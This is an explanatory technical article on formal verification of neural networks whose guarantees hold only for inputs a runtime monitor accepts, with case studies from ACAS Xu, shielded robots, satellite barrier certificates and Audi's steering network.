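# Formal guarantees for neural networks that hold only for inputs a runtime out-of-distribution check accepts

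## What does it mean to prove a property only for inputs that a runtime check accepts?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as required on every input in some set, whereas testing shows this only for the inputs tried. Neural networks are hard to verify. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, arranged in layers of units called neurons, and its numerical settings come from training on examples, so there is no design document to reason from. Proofs about networks often hold only for a restricted set of inputs, but a network in a car or an aircraft can receive camera images outside that set. In one design, engineers prove the property for the restricted set and add a check that examines every input at runtime. Inputs that the check rejects go to something else, such as a simpler controller or a human.

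### The verification problem and its input set

The verification problem takes much the same form everywhere. Given a network f, a set X of inputs, and a region R of forbidden outputs, the task is to prove that f(x) lies outside R for every x in X. A program called a verifier finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies in R), or gives up. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used at the field's annual contest, where each instance consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit.

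X is easy to write down when there are few inputs and each has a clear physical meaning. One of the contest's benchmarks, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft, so X can be a range for each number, and an aviation engineer can judge whether those ranges are right.

By contrast, the individual input values of an image network mean nothing on their own, and the largest such network in the contest takes about 150,000 of them. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, with a network from the carmaker Audi that computes, from a camera image, the next point a car should drive to. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering strongly to the left when the road bends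 strongly to the right. The steering condition is a simple inequality on the output, but they judged it practically impossible to express "road strongly bends to the right" as constraints on pixels.

The simplest choice is to let X include every possible input, with each pixel free to take any value between 0 and 1. Cheng and colleagues report that verification over this set always produces counterexamples, and that experts reject them because the images (pictures without texture, for instance) are so far from anything a camera records. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a similar problem with handwritten digits. The property tested was that whenever the network picks a certain digit, its confidence exceeds a threshold. Over all possible inputs, the counterexamples were often random noise. They became meaningful once the property applied only to inputs resembling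 the data. However, a second trained network was used to identify those inputs, so the restriction was only as good as that network.

The noise counterexamples are perfectly correct, of course. The network does misbehave on noise. The verifier has answered a question nobody wanted to ask.

Most image benchmarks in the contest are at the other extreme, with a tiny X. A typical one takes a test photograph and lets every pixel change by at most 1/255 of its range. Another allows camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof covers a small neighbourhood of one picture but not the next frame of the video. A few benchmarks instead attach an image generator in front of the network. In one, for an aircraft taxiing on the ground, the inputs become the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. X is again easy to interpret, but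 the theorem covers only images that the generator can draw. The verifier cannot check whether the real camera produces images like those.

### From a proof with an assumption to a monitored assumption

All these proofs are conditional guarantees: if the assumption holds, the property holds. Software verification has a well-developed theory of such statements under the name of assume-guarantee reasoning. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, write them as triples ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, where M is a component, P a property and A an assumption about M's surroundings. The triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also guarantees P. The simplest rule for using triples has two premises:

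1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: the component M₁ guarantees P, given A.
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: the rest of the system, M₂, satisfies A without any assumption of its own.

These premises imply that M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P. The rule is sound, meaning that true premises never lead to a false conclusion. A must be chosen carefully, because a very demanding assumption makes the first premise easy to prove but the second hopeless. Verifiers therefore look for assumptions that exclude as little as possible. The ideal is the weakest assumption, which excludes only environments in which P would fail.

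For a network that reads a camera, M₂ is the street, including the weather and everyone on it. Nobody has a model of the street on which to prove the second premise. Ordinary software has a milder form of the same problem whenever its developers do not know in advance where it will run, and Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, proposed to check the assumption during operation instead. A contract that read A ⇒ G (the assumption implies the guarantee) becomes

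(A ⇒ G) ∧ (¬A ⇒ Alarm).

The system is now guaranteed either to satisfy G or to raise an alarm. This is weaker than guaranteeing G unconditionally, but developers might be able to meet it without a model of the street. It does require a monitor that can tell whether A holds.

Sokolsky and colleagues distinguish the assumption in the contract from the condition their monitor checks, which they call the internal assumption. The two may differ because the monitor sits inside the application's code and receives data only after an input library has processed it. Their example is a small program that adds up the distance travelled from a stream of GPS points. The contract requires one point per line, each with a timestamp, a latitude and a longitude, all within sensible ranges and in time order. One version of the program reads number by number and skips over line breaks. The other reads a whole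 line, takes the first three numbers and ignores the rest. They construct the same monitor for both versions.

Suppose an upgraded sensor adds altitude to every line. The number-by-number version reads the altitude as the next timestamp, some value soon falls outside its permitted range, and the monitor raises repeated alarms. The line-by-line version ignores the altitude and computes the right distance. If instead the line breaks disappear, the number-by-number version still works, but the line-by-line version reads the entire journey as a single line, uses the first point and discards the others. It computes the wrong distance, and the monitor raises no alarm because every value it received was within its permitted range.

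A proof before deployment can establish that inputs satisfying the contract never set off this monitor. It does not establish that every input violating the contract will set it off. The missing line breaks in the GPS program show why, since the information needed to detect the violation is lost before it reaches the monitor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, an agenda paper from 2026, makes the corresponding point about systems with learned perception, where a monitor is valid only if the representations it reads correctly reflect the physical situation. The problem is arguably worse there than in the GPS program, because an input library at least has documentation, which learned perception lacks.

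### Network, monitor, fallback, and four sets of inputs

For neural networks, the design has three parts: a network with a conditional guarantee, a runtime monitor and a fallback. The monitor examines each input, or the network's internal values on that input, and either accepts the input or raises an alarm. The set of inputs it accepts is the envelope. The fallback is whatever the system does after an alarm. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, mention switching to a backup controller, carrying out a recovery manoeuvre and asking a human for help.

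*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a robotics design that combines a proof, a runtime check and a fallback. Before deployment, a verifier divides the possible inputs of a decision module into a certified region, where the module provably satisfies its safety properties, and a remainder. At runtime, a component called a shield checks whether the current input is in the certified region. If it is, the shield passes the module's action through unchanged. If it isn't, the shield replaces any unsafe action with a certified safe one. The computationally demanding proof runs once, and only the fast membership test runs at every step.

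It is tempting to talk about such a system as if there were simply good inputs and bad ones. There are at least four sets to keep apart:

- The intended inputs come from the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, or ODD, and usually describe them in words and by collecting data.
- The accepted inputs are the ones inside the monitor's envelope.
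- The covered inputs are the ones for which somebody has proved the property.
- The correct inputs, for want of a better name, are the ones on which the network in fact gives the right answer.

A supermarket scale might use a camera to recognise fruit. Its makers intend it for loose fruit, one kind at a time. A runtime monitor accepts an image if its average brightness lies within the range of the training images. The proof covers every image that differs only minutely from one of a set of reference photographs, and shows that the image gets the same label as that photograph.

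| On the scale | Intended | Accepted | Covered | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An apple in the shadow of a customer's coat, labelled "apple" | yes | no | no | yes |
| A greenish lemon, nearly identical to a reference photo, labelled "lime" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A toy car, labelled "pear" | no | yes | no | no |
| A bagged apple, nearly identical to a photo that slipped into the reference collection, labelled "apple" | no | yes | yes | yes |

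Any two columns differ in at least one row. The lemon is perhaps the most troubling case. The proof is valid, the input is one the makers had in mind, and the monitor rightly accepts it, but the customer still pays for limes. The makers proved only that the label is stable, so the proof holds even though the label is wrong.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish similar sets of inputs for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing: the ODD, the training distribution and the "model scope", meaning the inputs that the network gets right. Their system includes no proof, so it has no set of inputs that a proof covers. They point out that the model scope is purely theoretical, since drawing its boundary would require the true answer for every possible image.

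An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is, roughly, one unlike the inputs on which the network trained. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) note in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that machine learning defines the concept ambiguously, and Dario and colleagues narrow it to inputs that are unlike the training data but still inside the ODD. Under either usage, an OOD input can be one the network is intended to handle. The network can also be right about an OOD input or wrong about a familiar one. Training data don't reliably match the intended conditions either. When Dario and colleagues compared 12,212 synthetic training images of runways with the range of positions and angles that defines a normal landing approach, only about 64% fell inside it. They removed the others before training.

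### Assumptions the monitor computes and assumptions it estimates

The value of a monitor's acceptance depends on how the condition it checks relates to the assumption in the proof. Sometimes the two are the same. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a neuron near the end of the network took values between −0.1 and 0.6 over the whole training set. The proof covers only the layers after that point and assumes that the neuron's value lies in this interval. The monitor can check this assumption directly at runtime, without assessing road or weather conditions.

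By contrast, the emergency braking system used as the running example in *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) relies on an estimated assumption. The manufacturer of the system's laser distance sensor guarantees a bound on the sensor's error, provided that the air is free of particles such as rain and snow. The car's computer can't check that condition directly. A camera image or the wiper setting might be evidence for it, sometimes good evidence, but a monitor built on them could be wrong while working exactly as designed.

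For neural networks, a standard assumption of this sort is "no distribution shift", an example given by Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*. It requires the data arriving in operation to follow the same distribution as the data used in design. This cannot be checked from a single image, because a distribution describes a whole stream of images. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) lists bounded perception error among the rigid assumptions behind guarantees for vision-based systems. That is no easier to observe, because checking it directly would require the true answer, which the car relies on the network to estimate.

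Li and colleagues describe an assumption as the bridge between a fact about a model and a fact about the deployed system. Their survey suggests that papers often leave these assumptions unstated, which makes it hard for a monitor to estimate whether they hold. The survey covered 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024. Sensing and perception accounted for only 8.5% of the labels it gave to assumptions, and papers rarely stated assumptions about the neural components.

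The same monitor can be used for either kind of assumption. The check on the neuron's range decides whether the assumption holds if the proof assumes that the neuron lies between −0.1 and 0.6, but it provides only evidence if the proof assumes that the image shows a dry motorway in daylight. The result of a check may be only loosely connected to the guarantee. For example, Ruchkin and colleagues note that it is unclear to what extent an out-of-distribution image of a stop sign invalidates a guarantee that a car will not collide. Their monitors therefore report a probability that the assumption holds.

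A monitor that estimates whether an input satisfies the assumption can make two kinds of error. It can accept an input that violates the assumption, which is a miss, or reject one that satisfies it, which is a false alarm. The miss rate is the fraction of inputs violating the assumption that the monitor accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of inputs satisfying it that the monitor rejects. If 100 of 1,000 images violate the assumption and the monitor accepts 5 of those, the miss rate is 5%. If it also rejects 18 of the other 900, the false-alarm rate is 2%. When the monitor can check the assumption directly, neither error can occur unless the check has a bug, because the monitor accepts an input exactly when it finds the assumption true.

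Both terms refer to the assumption, but not every author counts that way. Dario and colleagues score their monitors against the network's mistakes, by counting the dangerous images that a monitor lets through and the safe ones that it wrongly rejects. The two ways of counting can give quite different totals. For example, when the line-by-line GPS program receives an unexpected altitude, it violates its contract without any alarm, which is a miss by the definition above, even though it still gets the distance right.

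## How can a check on the raw input mark where a proof applies?

When a network reads only a few physical quantities, engineers can divide the range of possible inputs into pieces, try to prove the property on each piece, and store a list of the pieces where the proof succeeded. At runtime, a program directly checks whether the current input falls in one of the listed pieces. If it does, the proof applies, whether or not the input resembles the training data.

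### A lookup table behind the network

The ACAS Xu networks are compressed copies of lookup tables. The tables give the right advisory for each combination of distance, angles, speeds and timing, but they take up gigabytes, more than current aircraft computers can hold. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey et al., 2021) proposes using the network where it provably agrees with the table and keeping the table entries everywhere else.

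The table's grid lines cut the input space into boxes. For each box, a verifier computes which advisories the network can give anywhere inside it and compares them with the table's advisories for that box. Where the table gives different advisories at different corners of a box, the network may give any of them. If the verifier cannot confirm that the network and table are consistent, the box goes on a list together with its table entries. In flight, a check module searches the list. If the aircraft's state lies in a listed box, the system uses the table entry, and otherwise it uses the network. The team fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only aircraft with no vertical separation left, which reduced the problem to three quantities and 304,000 boxes. A fast approximate verifier handled the easy boxes, and two slower exact ones handled the rest.

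Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built a version that checks points instead of boxes, for two simplified open-source systems related to the real one. They needed no verifier because they could run every grid point through the networks and store the points where a network was wrong. The networks were right on 99.65% of points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. However, the guarantee covers only the grid points. At runtime the software rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate between points. Each angle has 41 grid values, so if they are evenly spaced, rounding can shift the direction of the other aircraft by up to 4.5 degrees.

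The saving in memory is less convincing than the guarantee. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals of 4.8 and 223 MiB with the 4 GiB needed for the real system's tables, but their simplified systems have far fewer states. An array with one byte per grid point, holding just the advisory, would take about 2 and 35 MiB. (They estimate that better encoding would bring the larger system down to about 20 MiB.)

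High average agreement also doesn't show where the errors are. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that networks do significantly worse in the regions where the system must order a turn than where it reports no conflict. A wrong advisory matters most in the regions that require a turn, so the retained table entries do more for safety than their share of the input space suggests.

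Claire Pagetti, a co-author of the 2021 design, called ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" in a talk (Pagetti (2022)), because the table supplies a reference answer for every state. Its operational design domain is also simple, and Pagetti (2023) defines it as a set of predefined input ranges. Few other applications have a reference answer for every state or a domain this simple.

### A stored region for a robot

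Designers can write rules that a robot's actions must obey, even though they have no table of right answers. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) began with a shield that checks every proposed action against such rules. Checking every action multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40 in a simple simulated navigation task, so they looked for the inputs on which the network could act without the shield.

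The offline work starts with the whole input domain as one box. A program called ε-ProVe draws random inputs from the box and runs the network on them. It marks the box safe if every sampled action obeys the rules and unsafe if every one breaks them. If the results are mixed, it cuts the box in half and repeats this on both halves, down to a minimum size. Random samples can miss a small pocket of bad inputs, so an exact verifier then examines every box marked safe and reclassifies it if it finds a counterexample.

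This left about 60,000 unsafe boxes on average, too many to search quickly at every step. Corsi and colleagues merged them into fewer, larger boxes that also covered some safe space, which causes false alarms but no misses. The shield then ran on 29% to 45% of steps, and the slowdown fell to between 13-fold and 22-fold. Exact verification took about two hours per network, while the sampling took a few minutes. In their second task, a robot navigating by distance sensors, they skipped exact verification to save time.

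*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* applies the method to robots that follow instructions and use camera images. A large controller, usually built from pretrained language and vision models, turns the task inputs into a code of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small safety module with two layers of 32 neurons receives this code and a few sensor readings, then chooses the action. The indoor robot's readings are 11 laser distances spread over the half-circle in front of it.

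One of the indoor robot's five rules forbids driving forward when the three middle distances are at most 20 centimetres. Read literally, the rule applies only when all three are that short. Neighbouring rays are about six centimetres apart at that distance, so a thin chair leg could hit one ray and miss the others, and the rule wouldn't apply.

ε-ProVe partitions the joint domain of sensor readings and codes, and the shield overrides actions only outside the certified boxes. The simulations gave these results:

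| Task | Certified share of domain | Steps overridden | Success, without and with shield | Violations, without and with shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2D playground | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Indoor robot, custom controller | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1%, 71.3% | 1.3%, 0% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf controller | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1%, 68.2% | 2.7%, 0% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6%, 87.2% | 1.6%, 0% |

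The certified share of the domain is a poor predictor of how much the shield interferes. The off-the-shelf controller had a larger certified share than the custom one, yet the shield overrode it about nine times as often and its success rate fell by 12 percentage points. Interference depends on how often the robot enters the uncertified part of the domain and what the controller commands there.

### How certain is the certified region?

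*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* calls the certified region provably safe, but the certificate comes from sampling, not from the exact check that Corsi and colleagues ran in their first task. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 99.99%, at most 0.5% of the region's volume violates a rule.

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) derives the guarantee behind ε-ProVe. If less than a fraction R of a box is safe, the chance that n random samples all land in the safe part is below Rⁿ. So if all n samples are safe, at least a fraction R of the box is safe, with confidence 1 − Rⁿ. The simulations used 3,500 samples per box. With R = 0.995, Rⁿ is about 0.00000002, so the chance of an error in any box stays small even across thousands of boxes.

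A test on a physical robot used only 100 samples per box and the same limit of 0.5%, with a stated confidence of 97.6%. Rⁿ is then about 0.61, so the formula gives only 39% confidence for a single box. Justifying the stated 97.6% would take a different argument, perhaps one that averages over many boxes.

Half a per cent of the volume is also not half a per cent of the robot's time. The bound on the shielded robot's violation rate is

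violation rate ≤ ρ · d · μ,

where ρ is the 0.5%, μ is the certified share of the domain, and d is the highest density with which the robot visits any part of the domain, compared with spreading its time evenly. If the indoor robot with the custom controller spent all its time in one 250th of the domain, d would be at least 250 and the bound about 99%, which is no use to anyone. Its input consists of 23 numbers, and the combinations that actually occur almost certainly fill a much smaller fraction than that.

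This weakens an otherwise clever way of handling the learned code. The only thing proved about the controller that produces the code is that its last operation keeps each number between −1 and 1. The design is meant to make further proof unnecessary by requiring the rules to hold for every code in that range, so that even a controller that mistakes a wall for a doorway can't make the safety module drive into it. This argument would work with an exact verifier, but with sampling, the certificate could still be valid if all the controller's codes fell in the half per cent that the samples missed. That may be unlikely, but the 99.99% doesn't apply to a trained controller's codes, because they are not random samples from the range.

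The proof also does not show that the code represents the scene and the instruction correctly, so the robot may drive safely but to the wrong place. It cannot cover rules that depend on recognising objects, such as the paper's example that a robot should not put a glass near the edge of a table.

With five rules about 11 distances, a program could check every action at every step and catch any violation inside a certified box. Skipping the check makes more sense when the shield is slow, as it was for Corsi and colleagues. The partition is still useful before deployment because it shows where the network might need correction.

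On the physical robot, the shielded system had no collisions in 18 episodes, while the unshielded system had collisions in 5 of 18 (27.8%). That is encouraging, although zero in 18 is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%. The test also depended on the laser detecting obstacles. When a ray returns no valid reading, the software enters the maximum distance of three metres, so both the safety module and the shield treat an undetected obstacle as open floor. The program can check exactly whether the readings lie in a certified box, but it relies on an estimated assumption that they match the room.

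### Proving only the neighbourhood of the current state

A stored envelope requires proofs about many states the system will never visit. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, instead run the verifier during operation, on the states the system could reach in the next few seconds.

The verified property concerns a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state. The number must be at least zero for every starting state and negative for every unsafe one. A further condition on how the number changes as the system moves keeps it from falling below zero. If these conditions hold, the system can never reach an unsafe state. Here the barrier function is itself a neural network, and training alone doesn't ensure that it meets the conditions.

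At each step, the monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a time horizon, given a model of its motion and limits on its controls. If the region contains no unsafe state, no further check is needed. Otherwise, the monitor checks the conditions along the part of the barrier's zero line inside the region. The barrier function is linear wherever the same neurons are on, so each piece of this check is a small set of linear inequalities. If one fails, the monitor triggers the fallback.

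Henzinger and colleagues' proof depends on the monitor's timing. Suppose a new state arrives every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds' warning. Because the system keeps moving while the monitor computes, the monitor must look ahead 2ε + h seconds and finish each check in less than ε seconds. If it does, acceptance guarantees that the barrier conditions hold along the system's path for the next h seconds.

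They tested the method on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six numbers for relative position and velocity and a control step of 0.1 seconds. For a barrier network with 8 layers of 16 neurons, a conventional verifier had not finished after two hours. The monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step for every network they tried, with horizons of up to 20 seconds. That is well within the control step, but the theorem requires every check to finish in time, which an average can't establish. The checks take longer near the barrier's edge, where there are more pieces to verify and less time to react.

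On that same network, the monitor found violated conditions in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second horizon and in 164 with a 20-second horizon. Such a warning means that the barrier function is wrong somewhere the satellite could reach within that horizon, not that the satellite was about to leave the safe region. The method also assumes that the motion model and control limits are right. If a thruster is stronger than its stated limit, the satellite can leave the region that the monitor has verified.

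### When the boundary itself is learned

Sometimes engineers can't prove where a system is safe, but can find out by simulating it. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) defines the operational design domain as the conditions under which using the learned component doesn't endanger the system. The domain's boundary therefore depends on how the system behaves, whereas the term usually means the conditions the makers intend. The paper's monitor uses a sequence of observations to predict whether the system is about to leave the domain.

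Cheng and colleagues summarise a closely related method by Torfah, Xie and colleagues, also from 2022. A program runs the system in a simulator, where a formal specification can refer to events that the system cannot observe. The program learns a decision tree from these runs, which reaches a verdict through a series of simple questions about the system's observations. It then tests the tree for wrong verdicts and runs more simulations whenever it finds one.

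At runtime the tree can look just like a stored list of boxes. For example, it might accept any input with a speed below 15 metres per second and a distance to the next car above 40 metres. Checking those two numbers is exact and takes almost no time. But nobody has proved that the system is safe whenever both are in range. That assumption is estimated from the simulated runs, so the monitor can produce both misses and false alarms.

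More simulation can reduce some of these errors, such as a badly placed threshold. It can't help if two situations produce the same observations and only one of them is dangerous. If a dry road and an icy one give the same speed and distance readings, the tree must accept both or reject both. Testing inside the simulator also can't show whether its cars and roads behave like real ones.

### Why this works for distances but not for pixels

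Images are difficult partly because they have so many possible states. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding each input to a grid and enumerating every state, which suits networks like ACAS Xu. Each horizontal network that Christensen and colleagues tested has 53,792 grid points. A 28-by-28 image whose pixels are each either black or white has about 10²³⁶ possible states. Splitting the input space into boxes doesn't solve the problem, because halving the range of every pixel once produces the same number of boxes.

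Boxes can sometimes work even when there are many inputs. The outdoor robot's safety module has 131 inputs, and ε-ProVe made each box by halving the domain at most 20 times in succession, so at least 111 inputs kept their full range in every box. This could work because the rules depend on only three of the inputs, the robot's position and heading. An image can't be reduced to a few inputs in this way, because whether the road bends left depends on thousands of pixels together, and on a different set of pixels if the camera tilts.

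Recorded ranges don't help with images either. If engineers recorded the range of each pixel over a varied set of road photographs, nearly every pixel would be almost black in one picture and almost white in another. The box would then contain nearly all possible images, so it would again admit the noise counterexamples. Small boxes around individual photographs, like those in the verification contest, would exclude the noise but also reject nearly every new frame.

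## How does a check on hidden activations let part of a perception network be verified?

Recorded ranges are of little use for pixels, but they can work deeper inside a perception network. By its last few layers, the network has reduced the image to a much shorter list of numbers, the neurons' activations, which tend to reflect features of the whole scene, such as the course of the road. Cheng and colleagues used such a layer to verify part of Audi's waypoint network.

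### Cutting the network in two

Audi's network, a backup for a conventional system that lists the vehicles and lane markings in view, computes the waypoint and the car's orientation without making such a list. Networks of this type can take millions of pixels and have many layers, which makes them too large to verify whole. Cheng and colleagues therefore split the network after a late layer into a front, which ends with that layer, and a tail, which contains the remaining layers. For an image x, the front computes a vector v = front(x), with one number for each neuron in its last layer. The tail computes the network's output from v alone.

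The method has four steps:

1. Choose a layer close to the output and cut the network there.
2. Run the front on every training image and record the smallest and largest activation of each neuron in the cut layer. These ranges define a region of vectors.
3. Ask a verifier whether any vector in the region makes the tail produce a forbidden output.
4. If there is none, install a monitor that computes v for each new image and raises an alarm when v lies outside the region.

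Two lemmas justify ignoring the front during verification. Both also include a condition about the road, omitted for now. Lemma 1 states that if no vector v makes tail(v) forbidden, no image can make the network's output forbidden. This holds because front(x) is one of those vectors for every image x. Ignoring the front therefore can't make the verifier miss a violation, but it can make it report spurious ones, because a vector that makes tail(v) forbidden may not be one that any image produces.

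Lemma 1 is rarely useful by itself, since a tail that receives arbitrary numbers can output almost anything. Lemma 2 replaces "no vector whatsoever" with "no vector in S", where S is a set guaranteed to contain front(x) for every possible input x. Engineers can compute S by abstract interpretation, which passes a set of inputs through the network layer by layer, enlarging the result at each step to make sure it includes every reachable value. This often makes S too large for the proof to succeed. Even the smallest possible S would include the activations that noise images produce.

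The region from step 2 is smaller than S, and it is guaranteed to contain front(x) only for the training images. The guarantee is therefore conditional on front(x) lying in the region, in which case the output is not forbidden. Cheng and colleagues introduce the assumption that every image from the operational design domain, meaning the intended conditions, produces activations inside the region. No finite set of training images can establish that. With the monitor in place, the guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption, because the monitor directly checks whether each image's activations lie in the region. If the assumption is false, some ordinary images will set off alarms and the fallback will take over more often, but the proof still covers every image the monitor accepts.

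The verifier can analyse the tail exactly because all of its layers can be written as a mixed-integer linear program. Some layers consist of ReLU neurons, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Each of these neurons is represented by linear inequalities and one yes-or-no variable for whether it is on or off. The other layers perform batch normalisation, which in a trained network only rescales and shifts each value by fixed amounts, so linear inequalities are enough to represent them.

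The proof doesn't cover the front of the network, so it guarantees very little about how the network handles images. Suppose a fault made the front produce the same vector for every image, and that this vector lay inside the region. The monitor would accept every image, even a completely black one, and the theorem would still be true. The car would never receive a forbidden output, but the outputs it did receive would not depend on the camera image.

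### Boxes and differences

Recording a separate range for each neuron produces a box, and boxes contain many combinations that never occurred in training. A small example shows how this can ruin a proof. Suppose the cut layer has two neurons with activations a and b, the tail computes y = 2a − b, and any y of 0 or below is forbidden. Three training images give these values:

| Image | a | b | a − b | y = 2a − b |
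| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

All three outputs are safe. The box allows any a from 0.5 to 1.4 and any b from 0.2 to 1.2, including a = 0.5 with b = 1.2. That pair gives y = −0.2, so the proof fails. In the training data, however, a and b rise and fall together. If the engineers also record the difference a − b, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3, then y = a + (a − b) is at least 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the proof succeeds.

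The monitor must now also check the difference. If a new image produces the vector (0.5, 1.1), both numbers are within their ranges, but y is −0.1. A monitor that checked only the box would accept this image, but the extended monitor raises an alarm because the difference, −0.6, is far outside its recorded range.

The extra constraint also makes the monitor reject some safe vectors. For example, (1.2, 0.8) gives a safe y of 1.6, but its difference of 0.4 triggers an alarm. The proof assumes the same set that the monitor accepts, so shrinking that set to make the proof easier also makes the monitor reject more vectors.

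Engineers can instead loosen the check by adding a margin. In their 2023 tutorial on runtime monitoring, Cheng and colleagues extend each range by a small constant δ at both ends, so that a new image slightly beyond the training data doesn't set off an alarm. The proof must then cover the wider region. In the example, extending the ranges of a, b and a − b by δ lowers the smallest possible y to 0.6 − 2δ, so the proof still holds as long as δ is below 0.3.

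On the Audi network, recording only each neuron's minimum and maximum was often not enough. Cheng and colleagues therefore sometimes also recorded the differences between adjacent neurons in the layer, which standard machine-learning software can compute in a single instruction. But when every neuron in a layer receives all of the previous layer's outputs, the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so two neurons whose values always change together may be far apart. Checking every pair would take much more computation, since a layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, of which only 511 are adjacent.

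Another remedy in the tutorial is to sort the training activations into clusters and draw a separate box around each cluster. The monitor accepts a vector if it falls in any box. A verifier using this envelope would have to prove the property for each box.

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, had similar trouble with boxes on ResNet18, a widely used image classifier. They split the network just before its last layer, which turns 512 activations into scores for ten classes. They then checked whether the network's outputs are based on sensible features, for example whether the activations indicate wheels more strongly than ears whenever it outputs "truck". They used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to translate such words into activations.

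Their theorem is that the whole network satisfies a property on a set of images if and only if the last layer satisfies it on exactly the activations those images produce. A box also contains other activations, and Mangal and colleagues often traced violations to these. The violations were largest with one box around everything the network labelled "truck", smaller when they kept only the correctly labelled images, and smaller still when they split the trucks into 11 boxes. Two of the 11 had no violations, but each contained only a single point. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like proofs about the neighbourhood of a single photograph.

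### A learned stand-in for "the road bends right"

In the example above, some outputs were forbidden on every image, but the property that Cheng and colleagues wanted to prove depends on the road. Steering hard left is correct on a sharp left bend, so trying to prove that the network never does it ought to fail. The verifier has to consider only images with a right bend, and nobody can write a formula that picks them out.

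Cheng and colleagues train a small classifier, h, using images that people have labelled according to whether the road bends right. It takes the same activations v as the tail and outputs 1 for a right bend and 0 otherwise. Because h is a small network attached to the cut layer, the verifier can include it in the query and search the region for a vector v for which h(v) = 1 and tail(v) is forbidden. The requirement that h(v) = 1 is the extra condition in both lemmas. If no such vector exists, the network is safe on right bends, provided that h outputs 1 for them.

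That condition is strong. Cheng and colleagues first require h to be correct on every training image. They then assume "perfect generalisation", meaning that for every possible input, h outputs 1 exactly when the road bends right. Training can achieve the first requirement, but meeting it doesn't establish the second.

The finished proof therefore has two assumptions. A program can directly check whether v lies in the recorded region, but it can only estimate, using h(v), whether the road bends right. Engineers could avoid relying on this estimate by stating the theorem in terms of activations: whenever v is in the region and h(v) = 1, the network does not suggest steering far left. A program can check both conditions on every image, so no assumption about generalisation is necessary. But passengers need a guarantee about the actual road, and this theorem gives none when the road bends right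 and h fails to detect it.

The paper also considers what happens when h makes mistakes. Every image falls into one of four cases, and the symbols stand for the share of images in each:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h outputs 1 (the proof applies) | α | β |
| h outputs 0 (the proof does not apply) | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

The dangerous case, which has probability γ, is an image where the road bends right but h outputs 0, so the verification did not cover it even though the property should hold there. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network's output is also safe on any right bend in the training data that h misses.

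This figure can overstate how much the proof covers. Suppose that γ is 2% and α is 18%. Then 1 − γ is 98%, but most of that 98% consists of images without a right bend, to which the property doesn't apply. Right bends make up 18% + 2% = 20% of all images, and the proof omits 2% out of that 20%, or one right bend in ten.

The network might well steer correctly on an image that the proof doesn't cover. However, h and the tail receive the same activations, so their mistakes are likely to coincide. If glare makes the front produce activations typical of a left bend, the tail will probably steer left and h will probably output 0. The images that the proof doesn't cover may therefore be the ones on which the network fails. The bound of γ is still correct, but there is little reason to expect the true failure rate to be far below it.

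For images in the β group, h outputs 1 although the road is straight or bends left. The proof covers these images too. This doesn't make the proof invalid, but it can prevent the proof from succeeding. If h outputs 1 on a sharp left bend, the verifier will report the network's correct left turn as a violation.

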